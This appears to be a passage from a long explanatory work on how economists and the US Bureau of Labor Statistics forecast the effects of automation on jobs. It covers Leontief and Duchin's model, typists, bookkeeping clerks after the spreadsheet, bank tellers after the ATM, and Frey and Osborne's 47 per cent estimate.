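Unemployment in Britain passed three million in the 1980s. It rose fastest in 1980 and 1981, when a deep recession and a strong pound were closing factories and hardly any office had a personal computer, so the rise was weaker evidence for Jenkins and Sherman's forecast than it seemed. They had expected total employment to fall, but the number of people with jobs rose from about 25 million in 1979 to about 28 million in 2003, when unemployment was around 5 per cent.

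### Leontief and Duchin's model

Wassily Leontief, who had compared workers with horses during the automation debate, won a Nobel prize for input–output analysis, which traces what every industry buys from every other. He and the economist Faye Duchin used it in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986) to estimate how many workers the United States would need in 1990 and 2000. Their model covered 89 industries and 53 occupations, but an invented economy with two industries can show how it works.

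The first step is a table of purchases. Suppose paper mills spend 20 cents on insurance for every dollar of paper they make, and insurers spend 10 cents on paper for every dollar of insurance. The modeller then decides what households and other final buyers will want, say $90 million of insurance and $40 million of paper. Each industry has to supply those buyers and the other industry too:

insurance output = 90 + 0.2 × paper output

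paper output = 40 + 0.1 × insurance output

The solution is an output of $100 million of insurance and $50 million of paper. If each million dollars of insurance takes eight clerks and four other workers, and each million dollars of paper takes two clerks and eight others, the economy needs 900 clerks and 800 other workers.

The last step is to assume how quickly offices adopt new machines and how much time the machines save. Suppose that by 2000 offices do half their clerical work on word processors, and that this work then takes 40 per cent less time. They would then need a fifth fewer clerks for the same output.

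| | Clerks | Other workers | All workers | Clerks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 900 | 800 | 1,700 | 53% |
| New machines, same purchases | 720 | 800 | 1,520 | 47% |
| New machines adopted half as widely, same purchases | 810 | 800 | 1,610 | 50% |
| New machines, purchases up by about 12% | 805 | 895 | 1,700 | 47% |

The clerks' share of employment depends on the assumptions about adoption and time saved, but not on overall spending. Total employment depends just as much on that spending, which the modeller chose at the start. Leontief and Duchin's real model also counted the people who would make the new machines, whom the example leaves out.

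Leontief and Duchin ran the model with 1980 technology and again with rapid automation, keeping final purchases the same. With rapid automation, American industry needed over 20 million (11.7 per cent) fewer workers in 2000. The model projected that clerical workers would fall from 17.8 per cent of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4 per cent in 2000, because they assumed that offices would adopt electronic equipment quickly and save a lot of labour with it. Other economists objected at the time that forecasts of falling clerical employment overestimated office technology.

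The 20 million is the difference between two estimates of the labour needed to produce the same goods, not a forecast of unemployment. If 20 million workers are 11.7 per cent of the total, the total without further automation was about 171 million. In the model, there would have been work for more than 150 million people even with rapid automation, more than the American economy employed in 2000. The model probably overestimated the need for labour because it left out most of the other ways firms raise output per worker.

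Purchases were the same in both runs, so the model could not show people buying more as automation made things cheaper. *Unemployment, Structural Change and Globalization* criticises static calculations in general for leaving out such effects, which is a good reason not to use Leontief and Duchin's 20 million as an estimate of lost jobs. The criticism applies less to their clerical share, which would be the same if people bought more of everything.

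### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also used an input–output table as one part of its forecasting process. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, described the Bureau's process in the early 1980s as five linked economic models. The Bureau began with the size of the labour force and the growth of the economy, worked out what people would buy, and converted this into output and employment for each industry. In the 1987 round, for example, Personick (1987) projected that manufacturing employment would fall from 19 million to 18.2 million by 2000.

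The Bureau then divided each industry's jobs among occupations. A survey of employers showed what share of workers in each of 258 industries held each occupation. Analysts judged how technology, business practices and the demand for products would change these shares. They multiplied each new share by the industry's projected employment and added the results across industries to get projections for 480 occupations.

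If, for example, insurers employ 2 million people and 3 per cent of them are typists, there are 60,000 typists. If the Bureau expects the industry to grow to 2.4 million workers and the typists' share to fall to 2 per cent, it projects 48,000 typists. Their number falls by a fifth, less than the one-third fall in their share, because the industry grows.

Leontief and Duchin's method was therefore closer to the Bureau's than the results suggest. Both methods estimated output from purchases, then employment in each occupation from output. Leontief and Duchin disagreed with the Bureau mainly about how much machines would change the mix of workers by 2000, which nobody could work out from tables of past purchases.

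The Bureau saw early that typing would decline. Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein (1983), in *Occupational employment projections through 1995*, wrote that typists were "apt to decline due to word processors". Two years later, Silvestri and Lukasiewicz (1985), in *Occupational employment projections*, expected some clerical occupations to grow much more slowly than before. The Bureau had some reason not to predict anything more drastic. *Technological change and employment* (1987) noted that clerical employment had kept growing through three decades of such warnings.

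In the 1987 round, *A look at occupational employment trends to the year 2000* (Silvestri and Lukasiewicz, 1987) projected that the number of typists and word-processor operators would fall by 14 per cent, from 1,002,000 in 1986 to 862,000 in 2000. Over the same period, it projected 13 per cent more secretaries and 28 per cent fewer stenographers. Clerical and other administrative support jobs would grow by 11 per cent, from 19.9 to 22.1 million, but their share of all jobs would fall from 17.8 to 16.6 per cent.

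### The National Research Council's panel

In March 1984 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, set up a panel on technology and women's employment. Women held nearly 13 million clerical jobs, and people disagreed sharply about whether computers were creating or destroying such jobs. The historian Louise Tilly chaired the panel, whose members included economists, trade unionists and a Citicorp executive. The panel published its conclusions in *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986).

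The panel expected that over the next ten years clerical employment would grow more slowly and the mix of clerical jobs would keep changing, but not fast enough to require "fundamental alterations in employment policy regarding women". It warned that some workers would lose their jobs, that minority women, older women and those with little education would find it hardest to move to other work, and that newcomers might struggle to find entry-level jobs.

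The panel also acknowledged a "large degree of uncertainty" about its main conclusion and recommended stronger policies in case the changes proved more severe. This was sensible because the government could help displaced typists without knowing how many there would be. The panel was right about the following decade, when clerical employment kept growing, but its forecast ended before the steepest declines.

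### Clerical and total employment in 2000

*Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) checked a later set of the Bureau's projections. The table shows its results beside the two forecasts for 2000 published in 1986 and 1987.

| For the year 2000 | Clerical share of jobs | Clerical jobs | All jobs | Typists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin, rapid automation | 11.4% | about 18 million | over 150 million | – |
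| Silvestri and Lukasiewicz, from 1986 | 16.6% | 22.1 million | 133.0 million | 862,000 |
| Bureau projection from 1988 | 18.1% | 24.7 million | 136.2 million | 924,000 |
| Actual | 17.8% | 25.6 million | 143.8 million | 482,000 |

The Bureau changed its occupational categories more than once in these years, so small differences between the rows mean little. The totals count jobs, so a person with two jobs counts twice.

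The Bureau's later projection of clerical jobs was only 3.4 per cent too low, partly because large errors cancelled out. It projected over a million too many secretaries, stenographers and typists, but about 400,000 too few adjusters, investigators and collectors, who handle insurance claims, customers' complaints and unpaid bills. Firms employed 149,000 bill collectors in 1988. The Bureau expected 195,000 in 2000, but there were 330,000. The number of receptionists also grew faster than expected. Some of the growth was in jobs that few people would call office work, such as teachers' aides, whom the Bureau's tables of the 1980s counted as administrative support.

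Clerical employment has since fallen substantially. The Bureau's survey of employers counted about 23 million office and administrative support jobs in 2000 and about 18.5 million in 2023, when they made up 12 per cent of all jobs in the survey. Over roughly the same period, the number of Americans in work rose from about 137 million to more than 160 million.

### Direction, size and date

Leontief and Duchin's forecast of the clerical share of jobs was wrong for 2000 but close to the actual share in 2023. They forecast that 11.4 per cent of jobs, about 18 million, would be clerical in 2000, and the employer survey found 12 per cent, or 18.5 million, in 2023. The match is partly luck, because their model overestimated the total number of jobs in 2000, and much of the later decline came from email, online forms and customers serving themselves rather than the office machines they had in mind.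 Still, they were right that computers would greatly reduce the clerical share, and their main mistake was to assume that offices would change quickly.

The Bureau correctly projected that the number of typists would fall between 1988 and 2000, but it projected a loss of 61,000 and the actual loss was 503,000, about eight times as many. Alpert and Auyer recalculated each projection in two ways to find the cause. With the correct staffing patterns and the Bureau's projections of industry employment, the projected number of typists would have been only about 12 per cent off. With the correct industry employment and the Bureau's staffing patterns, it would have been 129 per cent too high, worse than the original error of 92 per cent. The industries that employed typists had grown more than expected, which hid part of the Bureau's overestimate of how many typists each would need.

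Silvestri and Lukasiewicz's low, moderate and high projections from 1987 ranged from 820,000 to 892,000 typists. The actual number was 482,000, well below even the low projection. The three versions assumed different rates of economic growth but similar changes in the mix of occupations, so a reader could have mistaken the narrow range for confidence about the effect of word processors.

The Bureau got the direction wrong for secretaries. It projected 385,000 more secretaries outside law and medicine, which would have been the seventh-largest gain of any occupation, but the number fell by 59,000. Alpert and Auyer give the familiar explanation that managers shared secretaries and did more of the work themselves. In the Bureau's method, this change should have appeared as a fall in secretaries' share of workers in almost every industry. To predict it, an analyst had to guess what work managers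 would be willing to do themselves.

The Bureau sometimes overestimated the effect of automation on jobs. It expected machines to reduce the number of hand packers by 12 per cent, but the number rose by 60 per cent. It expected bar-code readers to hold the growth in cashiers to 13 per cent, but the number grew by 42 per cent. Ten of the twenty occupations with the largest projected losses grew.

### Where projecting from current patterns worked

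The Bureau did best with the labour force, the number of people working or looking for work. It projected the labour force of 2000 five times, and according to *Evaluation of Labor Force Projections* (2003) every projection was within 1.5 per cent of the actual 140.9 million. Nearly everyone who would be working in 2000 had already been born, and the share of people in each age group who want a job usually changes slowly.

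Large groups of occupations were also fairly easy to project. Alpert and Auyer found that the Bureau correctly projected the direction of change for eight of nine major groups, and that its error was under 5 per cent for five of the nine. Within a large group, opposite errors for individual occupations, such as secretaries and bill collectors, can cancel out. The average error was 14.8 per cent for occupations with at least 600,000 workers and 32.7 per cent for those with 25,000 to 50,000.

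An accurate forecast for one occupation can also be luck. The Bureau's projection of 290,000 file clerks for 2000 matched the actual number, but only because two errors offset each other. Alpert and Auyer recalculated the projection and found that it would have been wrong by 11 per cent if only the staffing patterns had been corrected, and by 12 per cent if only industry employment had been.

Alpert and Auyer report that the Bureau correctly predicted whether employment would grow or decline in roughly 70 per cent of 338 occupations. Predicting growth for all of them would have been about as accurate, at 69 per cent, because 232 grew. The Bureau foresaw only 32 of the 106 declines, which are what most people want to know about when they ask whether a machine will take a job.

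Stekler and Thomas (2005) used a similar test in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*. They found that in most cases the Bureau's projections were about as accurate as simply extending past patterns. Rosenthal (1999), the official in charge of the programme, concluded in *The quality of BLS projections* that the Bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate despite fifty years of changes in method.

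Recent projections have been somewhat more accurate, especially for office work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012 to 2022 compared the agency's projections with a simple rule that every occupation keeps its current share of employment. The Bureau's total error for detailed occupations was only about 4 per cent smaller than the rule's, but for office and administrative support it was 28 per cent smaller. By 2012 the decline of these jobs was well under way, so analysts could project an existing trend. For 2014 to 2024, the Bureau reports that it correctly projected growth or decline for 86 per cent of occupational groups.

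### How the Bureau treats AI

The Bureau handles AI much as it handled word processors. It described its approach in its journal, the *Monthly Labor Review*, in February 2025. Analysts look for occupations whose main tasks AI could do or speed up, judge how many fewer workers each industry will need for the same output, and adjust the staffing patterns. They also consider whether demand for the work will grow. They projected that from 2023 to 2033 the number of insurance claims adjusters would fall by 4.4 per cent, while the number of software developers would rise by 17.9 per cent because growing demand for software would outweigh the time AI saved.

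The Bureau's analysts expect the effects of AI to come gradually, as those of earlier technologies usually did. Offices took decades to reorganise around computers, and Leontief and Duchin were wrong about 2000 because they expected faster change. But the Bureau also expected gradual change for typists in 1988, and half of those jobs disappeared in twelve years. If employers reorganise around AI that quickly, the Bureau may again name the right occupations but greatly underestimate the losses.

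## Bookkeepers after the spreadsheet and bank tellers after the cash machine

Bookkeeping clerks and bank tellers each lost a central task to a machine in the last quarter of the twentieth century. People who expect AI to spare most jobs often cite both cases, because the number of accountants rose after the electronic spreadsheet appeared and the number of tellers held up for decades after the cash machine did. But they overstate the spreadsheet's effect on accounting jobs, and the number of tellers has since fallen.

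### Recalculating a paper spreadsheet

Before 1979 a spreadsheet was a wide sheet of ruled paper, typically with a row for each kind of income or cost and a column for each month. If a company's rent went up from April, a clerk had to rub out and rewrite 39 figures: the rent, total costs, profit and closing cash balance for each of nine months, and the year's totals for rent, costs and profit. A mistake in April made every later cash balance wrong. Companies also copied the results of several sheets onto a master sheet, which then needed correcting too. A passage quoted in the blog post *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* describes spending hours on one alteration with a pencil, eraser and desk calculator.

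Dan Bricklin, a programmer, had the idea of putting the sheet inside a computer. In the resulting program, VisiCalc, a box could hold a formula instead of a number. The box for April's profit, for example, might subtract April's costs from April's income. When someone typed in a new rent, all 39 figures changed at once.

Allen Sneider, an accountant, became the first registered owner of the spreadsheet program VisiCalc after seeing a prototype in his local computer shop. The program did in seconds what used to take a person a day, and people began asking accountants like Sneider to do more, according to the presenter of a Planet Money radio report carried by WUWM (2015). Clients could now ask what would happen if sales fell by a tenth or a loan cost more, questions that had rarely been worth a day's work each. In *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, an essay from the program's early years carried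 by Pocket, the journalist Steven Levy remarks that the spreadsheet had made being an accountant "almost sexy".

### Fewer clerks and more accountants

Planet Money found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks but 600,000 more accountants than in 1980, the first full year the VisiCalc spreadsheet was on sale. BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* repeats both figures and gives the usual explanation, that people wanted more number-crunching because it had become cheaper and more useful.

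Most of the increase in accountants, however, only matched the growth in total American employment, which rose by about half in the 35 years after 1980. There were about a million accountants and auditors in 1980, so growth at that rate would have added about 500,000. The count leaves out financial and management analysts, who do much of the "what if" work, so it probably understates the new demand.

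The clerks' losses also look much larger when compared with the growth in total employment. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018. If their number had grown as fast as total employment, there would have been about 2.5 million in 2018.

The spreadsheet probably didn't cause most of this. Clerks spent much of their time recording sales and bills in ledgers, adding up accounts and checking them against bank statements. Companies had begun to computerise payroll and billing long before 1979, and specialised accounting programs later took over much of the recording. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* attributes the further decline it projects, from 1,532,400 jobs in 2025 to 1,446,800 in 2035, to software in general. Planet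 Money compared employment at two dates, which can't separate the spreadsheet's effect from that of other programs.

The Bureau's 1.53 million is not comparable with Autor and Thompson's 1.62 million for 1980, because the sources count differently. Comparing them would make it seem that hardly any jobs had disappeared. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* lists only 1.17 million clerks in 2024, close to Autor and Thompson's figure for 2018.

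### Higher pay for the clerks who remained

Bookkeeping clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17 between 1980 and 2018, while their numbers fell by almost a third. Computers also changed the work of stock and inventory clerks, but their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their average pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for people. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping and kept the harder problems, so fewer people were qualified for the job and those who were could earn more. Stock clerks lost the more skilled parts of their work, such as computing prices, and kept counting, shelving and weighing, which almost anyone could do. Autor and Thompson tested this explanation by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations.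 They judged how specialised each task was by how rare its words were in ordinary writing. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that had lost their simpler tasks, while those that had lost their harder tasks tended to have lower pay and more workers.

Autor and Thompson (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because companies needed only so much bookkeeping. This seems at least as likely. A company with 500 invoices a month doesn't write more of them because recording each one has become cheaper, though its managers may ask for more forecasts. The growth of online shopping probably also affected the number of stock clerks. Autor and Thompson use the two occupations to warn against assuming that automation always pushes workers into worse-paid jobs.

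An occupation's average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If an office has two clerks earning $12 an hour and two earning $18, the average is $15. If it lays off the two lower-paid clerks, the average rises to $18.

As far as anyone can tell, bookkeeping clerks did not generally become the new accountants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* lists a bachelor's degree as the usual requirement, while clerks typically have some college education but no degree. The Bureau notes that some clerks do become accountants with experience and more education, but gives no number. The move would raise their pay considerably, since median pay in May 2025 was $50,670 for clerks and $83,680 for accountants. About 86 per cent of clerks are women, and their average age is 49. The clerks' age suggests that the occupation has been shrinking partly because employers hire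 few young people.

### Tellers per branch and the number of branches

Before cash machines, customers had to see a teller to withdraw money, check a balance or move money between accounts. The first American machine appeared in 1968, according to the Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology*. Customers were slow to adopt the machines. When Citibank installed them across its branches in 1977, most customers at one branch in Queens preferred to queue for a teller. But a transaction cost the bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller, according to Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. The number of machines per million Americans rose from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000.

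In *Toil and Technology* (2015), an article for the IMF's magazine, James Bessen gave the best-known explanation of why teller jobs survived the cash machine. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. With less cash to handle, tellers spent more time getting to know customers and selling them loans, cards and other services.

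Employment is the number of tellers per branch multiplied by the number of branches. Starting with 100 branches:

| | Branches | Tellers per branch | Tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2004 | 143 | 13 | 1,859 |
| 2004, if tellers had held steady | 154 | 13 | 2,000 |

Bessen's own figures therefore imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 per cent, and it fell even allowing for rounding. New branches replaced most but not all of the teller jobs lost in cities, so any growth in the national total must have come from elsewhere, such as branches outside cities.

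The growth in branches itself lowered the average number of tellers per branch, because many of the new branches were small counters in supermarkets and shopping centres. If the 43 new branches in the example had five tellers each, the original 100 would still have had about 16 each, not 13. Some of the fall that Bessen attributes to cash machines may therefore have come from banks opening smaller branches.

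### Relaxed branching laws

Banks may have opened many of these branches because the law began to allow it. Until the 1970s many American states limited the number of branches a bank could have, and some allowed none. States relaxed these rules over the next two decades, and a 1994 federal law let banks open branches across state lines. The number of commercial bank branches rose from 21,839 in the early 1970s to 57,788 at the end of 1996, according to figures from the federal deposit insurer reported in BankersOnline's *Statistics, Facts & Such*. Some of these were the former head offices of banks that had merged, but the total number of head offices and branches still nearly doubled, from about 35,000 to 67,000.

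Cash machines spread during the same decades, so the timing fits both explanations. Comparing states that relaxed their laws in different years would help separate them, but Bessen's article gives only national totals. In a passage Oks quotes, the economist David Autor mentions both causes without saying which mattered more. The two probably reinforced each other. At 2006 pay, employing seven fewer tellers would have saved a branch roughly $150,000 a year in wages. That must have made some new branches worth opening, but only where banks were allowed to open them. Cash machines also did not legally count as branches, so banks could put them where the law barred branches.

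### Tellers from 1970 to 2025

The number of tellers had been falling for some time when their survival became a popular story. The American Bankers Association counted 443,000 at the end of 1995, 12 per cent fewer than ten years earlier, according to American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage*. Cash machine transactions had doubled in that time. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, noted that banks had cut staff considerably over the decade while the industry grew strongly. Radecki (1997), in *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking*, described large banks replacing traditional branches with branches in supermarkets to save money.

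The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the decline to continue. It projected a loss of 31,000 teller jobs in *Occupations losing the largest number of jobs, projected 1998-2008* and 59,000 in *Employment decline in selected occupations, projected 2000-10*. Instead, banks opened more branches, kept them open longer and hired more tellers, about a quarter of them part-time.

By 2006 there were 608,000 tellers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 689,000 for 2016 in the *Tellers* entry of its careers handbook. The actual number was 502,700, according to a copy of the Bureau's later figures on CareerPlanner. The Bureau had made this projection shortly before teller numbers fell, and had earlier projected losses shortly before they rose. Its 2007 handbook mentioned cash machines, debit cards and internet banking as long-run threats to tellers, but gave more weight to the branches that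 banks were opening. In 2012 the Bureau still expected the number to rise slightly, from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,300 in 2020.

| | 1970 | 1985 | 1995 | 2006 | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 | 2035 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers (thousands) | under 300 | 503 | 443 | 608 | 560 | 503 | 339 | 295 |

The first figure comes from *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, published by the University of Michigan's Ford School, the next two from the bankers' association, and the rest from the Bureau. The association may have counted fewer kinds of institution, so the rise between 1995 and 2006 was probably smaller than it looks. The Bureau's own figures show a fall of 44 per cent between 2006 and 2025.

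### Customers who stopped visiting

Oks attributes the fall to the iPhone. Once customers could check balances, pay people and deposit cheques on a phone, they had little reason to visit a branch. A 2003 law had helped by letting banks process images of cheques instead of the paper originals. In a 2024 survey for the American Bankers Association, cited in Vault's *Industry Outlook*, 67 per cent of Americans mostly used their accounts online or by phone, and 8 per cent mostly went to a branch. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

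Smartphones were probably the largest cause, but the number of tellers began to fall before most of the branches closed. *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, published by Brookings in 2019, reports that there were slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007. The number of tellers fell by 17 per cent between 2006 and 2016, so banks must at first have run their existing branches with fewer people. Internet banking on computers, debit cards and direct payment of wages had all been reducing visits before smartphones became common. The Brookings article cited tellers as a job that had survived, although more than 100,000 teller jobs had already gone by the time it was published.

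The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects that teller employment will fall a further 13 per cent by 2035. The Bureau expects banks to close more branches and to need fewer tellers in each, partly because newer cash machines can issue debit cards or connect customers to a distant teller by video. Tellers change jobs often, and the Bureau still projects about 26,800 openings a year to replace those who leave, so banks could cut about 4,500 teller jobs a year with few dismissals. The loss would fall largely on people looking for a first job. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that advertisements for teller jobs have dropped by almost two-thirds since 2010. It also finds that only 4 per cent of tellers move up to better-paid roles such as loan officer, far fewer than the story of tellers becoming salespeople might suggest.

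### Choosing the year

Politicians have used tellers to support opposite conclusions. As president, Barack Obama suggested that cash machines had reduced their numbers, when teller employment was still close to its peak. Vice-President J. D. Vance later told an interviewer that America has "more bank tellers today than we did when the ATM was created". Oks disagrees and says there are far fewer, but his figures, such as 164,000 in 2022, cover only full-time tellers. Vance was narrowly right on the Bureau's broader count of 339,200, which is higher than the 1970 figure. But total employment has roughly doubled since 1970, so tellers' share of it has fallen by nearly half. The comparison is still popular, and Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase".

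Oks concludes that machines displace workers when a new way of doing business makes their tasks unnecessary, and rarely by taking over tasks within an existing one. What happened to bank tellers fits this conclusion, but what happened to bookkeeping clerks doesn't. Companies still keep books, and software that did the clerks' tasks was enough to remove about a third of their jobs.

Less publicized technologies than the spreadsheet and the cash machine probably eliminated most of the jobs lost in these two occupations. The spreadsheet took over the recalculating, but other accounting software took over more of the clerks' daily work. The cash machine handed out money, but customers still went to the branch for other things until they could do those on a computer or a phone. Someone who predicted in 1977 that the cash machine would put tellers out of work would have been right that teller jobs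 would decline but wrong about the main cause, and the steep fall came more than thirty years later.

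## Two forecasts from the 2010s that have come due: 47 per cent of jobs, and radiologists

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation. They also scored 701 other occupations and concluded that about 47 per cent of American employment was "at risk". Three years later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the kind of AI that recognises images, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Frey and Osborne spoke loosely of a decade or two, and Hinton of five years or perhaps ten, so there is now some evidence to check both forecasts against.

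### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Economists at the time mostly assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as rules. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had argued in 2004 that nobody could write rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had driverless cars on the road. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, therefore started from three things computers still did badly, which they called bottlenecks: handling objects in untidy surroundings, being creative, and dealing with people.

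Frey and Osborne took descriptions of 702 occupations, covering 138 million jobs, from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they looked through the task lists of the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each one 1 if a computer could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They labelled 37 of the 70 automatable.

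They then picked nine characteristics from O\*NET to measure the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for handling objects. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Perceptiveness about other people, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social skills. Most of the scores reflect the level of ability a job needs. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is near the bottom and open-heart surgery is near the top.

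A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine characteristics related to the labels. Roughly speaking, it gave an occupation a high score, *f*, if the researchers had labelled similar occupations automatable, and then turned the score into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a score of 4 gives 0.98. An occupation very unlike any of the 70 gets a probability near 0.5.

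Frey and Osborne tested the program a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first higher about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the researchers' labels were consistent, but not that they were correct, since the program would have learned a consistent mistake just as well.

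In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) think there were such mistakes. For example, the group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although the official job description includes giving advice and some of the tasks involve interviewing staff. The group also assumed that the necessary data would be available, even though collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Frey and Osborne also gave little reason for choosing those nine characteristics from the 246 in the database.

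In the last step, Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability was at least 0.7, and then counted everyone who worked in it. This gave 47 per cent of employment, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19 per cent was in medium-risk occupations and 33 per cent in low-risk ones.

### What the figure meant

Frey and Osborne wrote: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They asked what computers could do, and left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also left out cases where a computer takes over some of a worker's tasks and the worker spends the time on others. They gave the period as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which runs to 2033 at the latest. They did not forecast mass unemployment, and expected low-skilled workers to move into work that needed creative and social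 skills.

The paper's wording was not always so careful. It opened with Keynes's warning about technological unemployment and described high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". A reader could easily take that as a forecast of job losses, and many did. Other researchers applied the scores to their own countries and put 35 per cent of jobs at risk in Finland and 59 per cent in Germany. In a 2025 podcast, SuperDataScience's *AI, Automation and the Future of Work*, Frey said that he and Osborne had not expected the "media storm".

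### Why another study found 9 per cent

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9 per cent, using the same cut-off as Frey and Osborne. They objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92 per cent probability of automation, for instance, but only 4 per cent of them do jobs that involve neither group work nor dealing with people face to face. Among bookkeeping clerks the share is 24 per cent.

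Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which individual workers reported the tasks they did. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with these tasks and with factors such as education, pay and firm size, then used the results to predict a separate score for each worker.

Frey and Osborne had given most occupations a score close to 0 or 1, while the new scores for individuals were mostly in between. With the cut-off for high risk at 0.7, a fairly small shift towards the middle makes a very large difference to how many jobs are counted. Suppose ten clerks have an average score of 0.71. If everyone gets the average, all ten count as high risk. If two of them score 0.95 and the other eight score 0.65, the average is still 0.71, but only two count as high risk.

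Some of this shift probably comes from the statistics rather than from real differences between workers, so the 9 per cent is not simply a corrected version of the 47. When researchers predict scores from characteristics that explain only part of the variation, the predictions fall closer to the average than the original scores. The survey also recorded only broad groups of occupations, so Arntz and colleagues had to estimate which of several scores best fitted each person.

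Both figures depend on the labels from the Oxford workshop, so they are not independent evidence about machines. If those labels overstated or understated what computers could do, both figures are wrong. According to Raphaela Hyee, a later OECD estimate along similar lines put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk across the countries it covered and 10 per cent in the United States.

Arntz and colleagues warned, as Frey and Osborne had, that their figure was not a forecast of job losses.

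### How the scores compare with later employment

Researchers have since checked whether occupations with high scores did worse than others. This tests how well the scores ranked occupations, but not any forecast of total job losses. If every occupation grew and the high-risk ones grew least, the ranking would be right even though a forecast of falling employment would be wrong.

That is roughly what the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) found. It tested the OECD's own risk scores, which had produced the 14 per cent estimate, against employment from 2012 to 2019. On average, employment grew by 6 per cent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 per cent in the other half. Total employment grew in all 21 countries, and no more slowly in those with more jobs at risk. Some scores were far off. Food preparation assistants, for example, had the highest risk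 of any occupation but the second-fastest growth.

Frey and Osborne's scores did less well. ITIF (2022), a technology-policy think-tank, compared them with American job growth from 2013 to 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk scores and weaker growth. Differences in the scores accounted for only about 7 per cent of the differences in growth. The number of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, rose by 16.4 per cent, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9 per cent.

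Coelli and Borland ran a harder test and found that the scores did not help to explain job growth from 2013 to 2018 after accounting for the older division of work into routine and non-routine, manual and mental. Five years is a short time to test a forecast covering a decade or two, but Frey and Osborne had argued that the older approach was out of date, and on this evidence it was at least as good as theirs.

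*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) examines 2019 to 2024. The table shows its results, as given in Chicago Fed slides, beside Frey and Osborne's three groups.

| Risk group | Probability of automation | Share of US jobs in 2010 | Average change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.7 or more | 47% | −2.6% |
| Medium | 0.3 to 0.7 | 19% | −6.3% |
| Low | below 0.3 | 33% | +1.9% |

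Low-risk occupations did best, as the scores implied, but medium-risk ones did worse than high-risk ones. The comparison includes only the 36 high-risk occupations that could be matched, and the pandemic disrupted work in these years. Average pay rose in all three groups, with the largest rise, 25.9 per cent, in the high-risk group, which suggests that employers still wanted these workers.

The common reading of the 47 per cent figure, that nearly half of jobs would disappear, has been badly wrong so far. About 17 million more Americans were in work in 2023 than in 2013. *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026) compared forecasts of mass job loss with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections and found that employment from 2010 to 2023 strongly supported the Bureau's. The Bureau had expected gradual change, an assumption that proved more accurate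 here than it had for typists.

### Frey and Osborne's second look

Frey and Osborne reviewed their forecast in 2023, after ChatGPT made language models famous. According to the Oxford Martin School, where both worked, they concluded that the bottlenecks still mattered but that AI might now replace people in many jobs done remotely. They expected people to keep the work done in person and the relationships built up over years. They also thought firms would avoid using AI alone where mistakes had serious consequences, because it sometimes invents facts.

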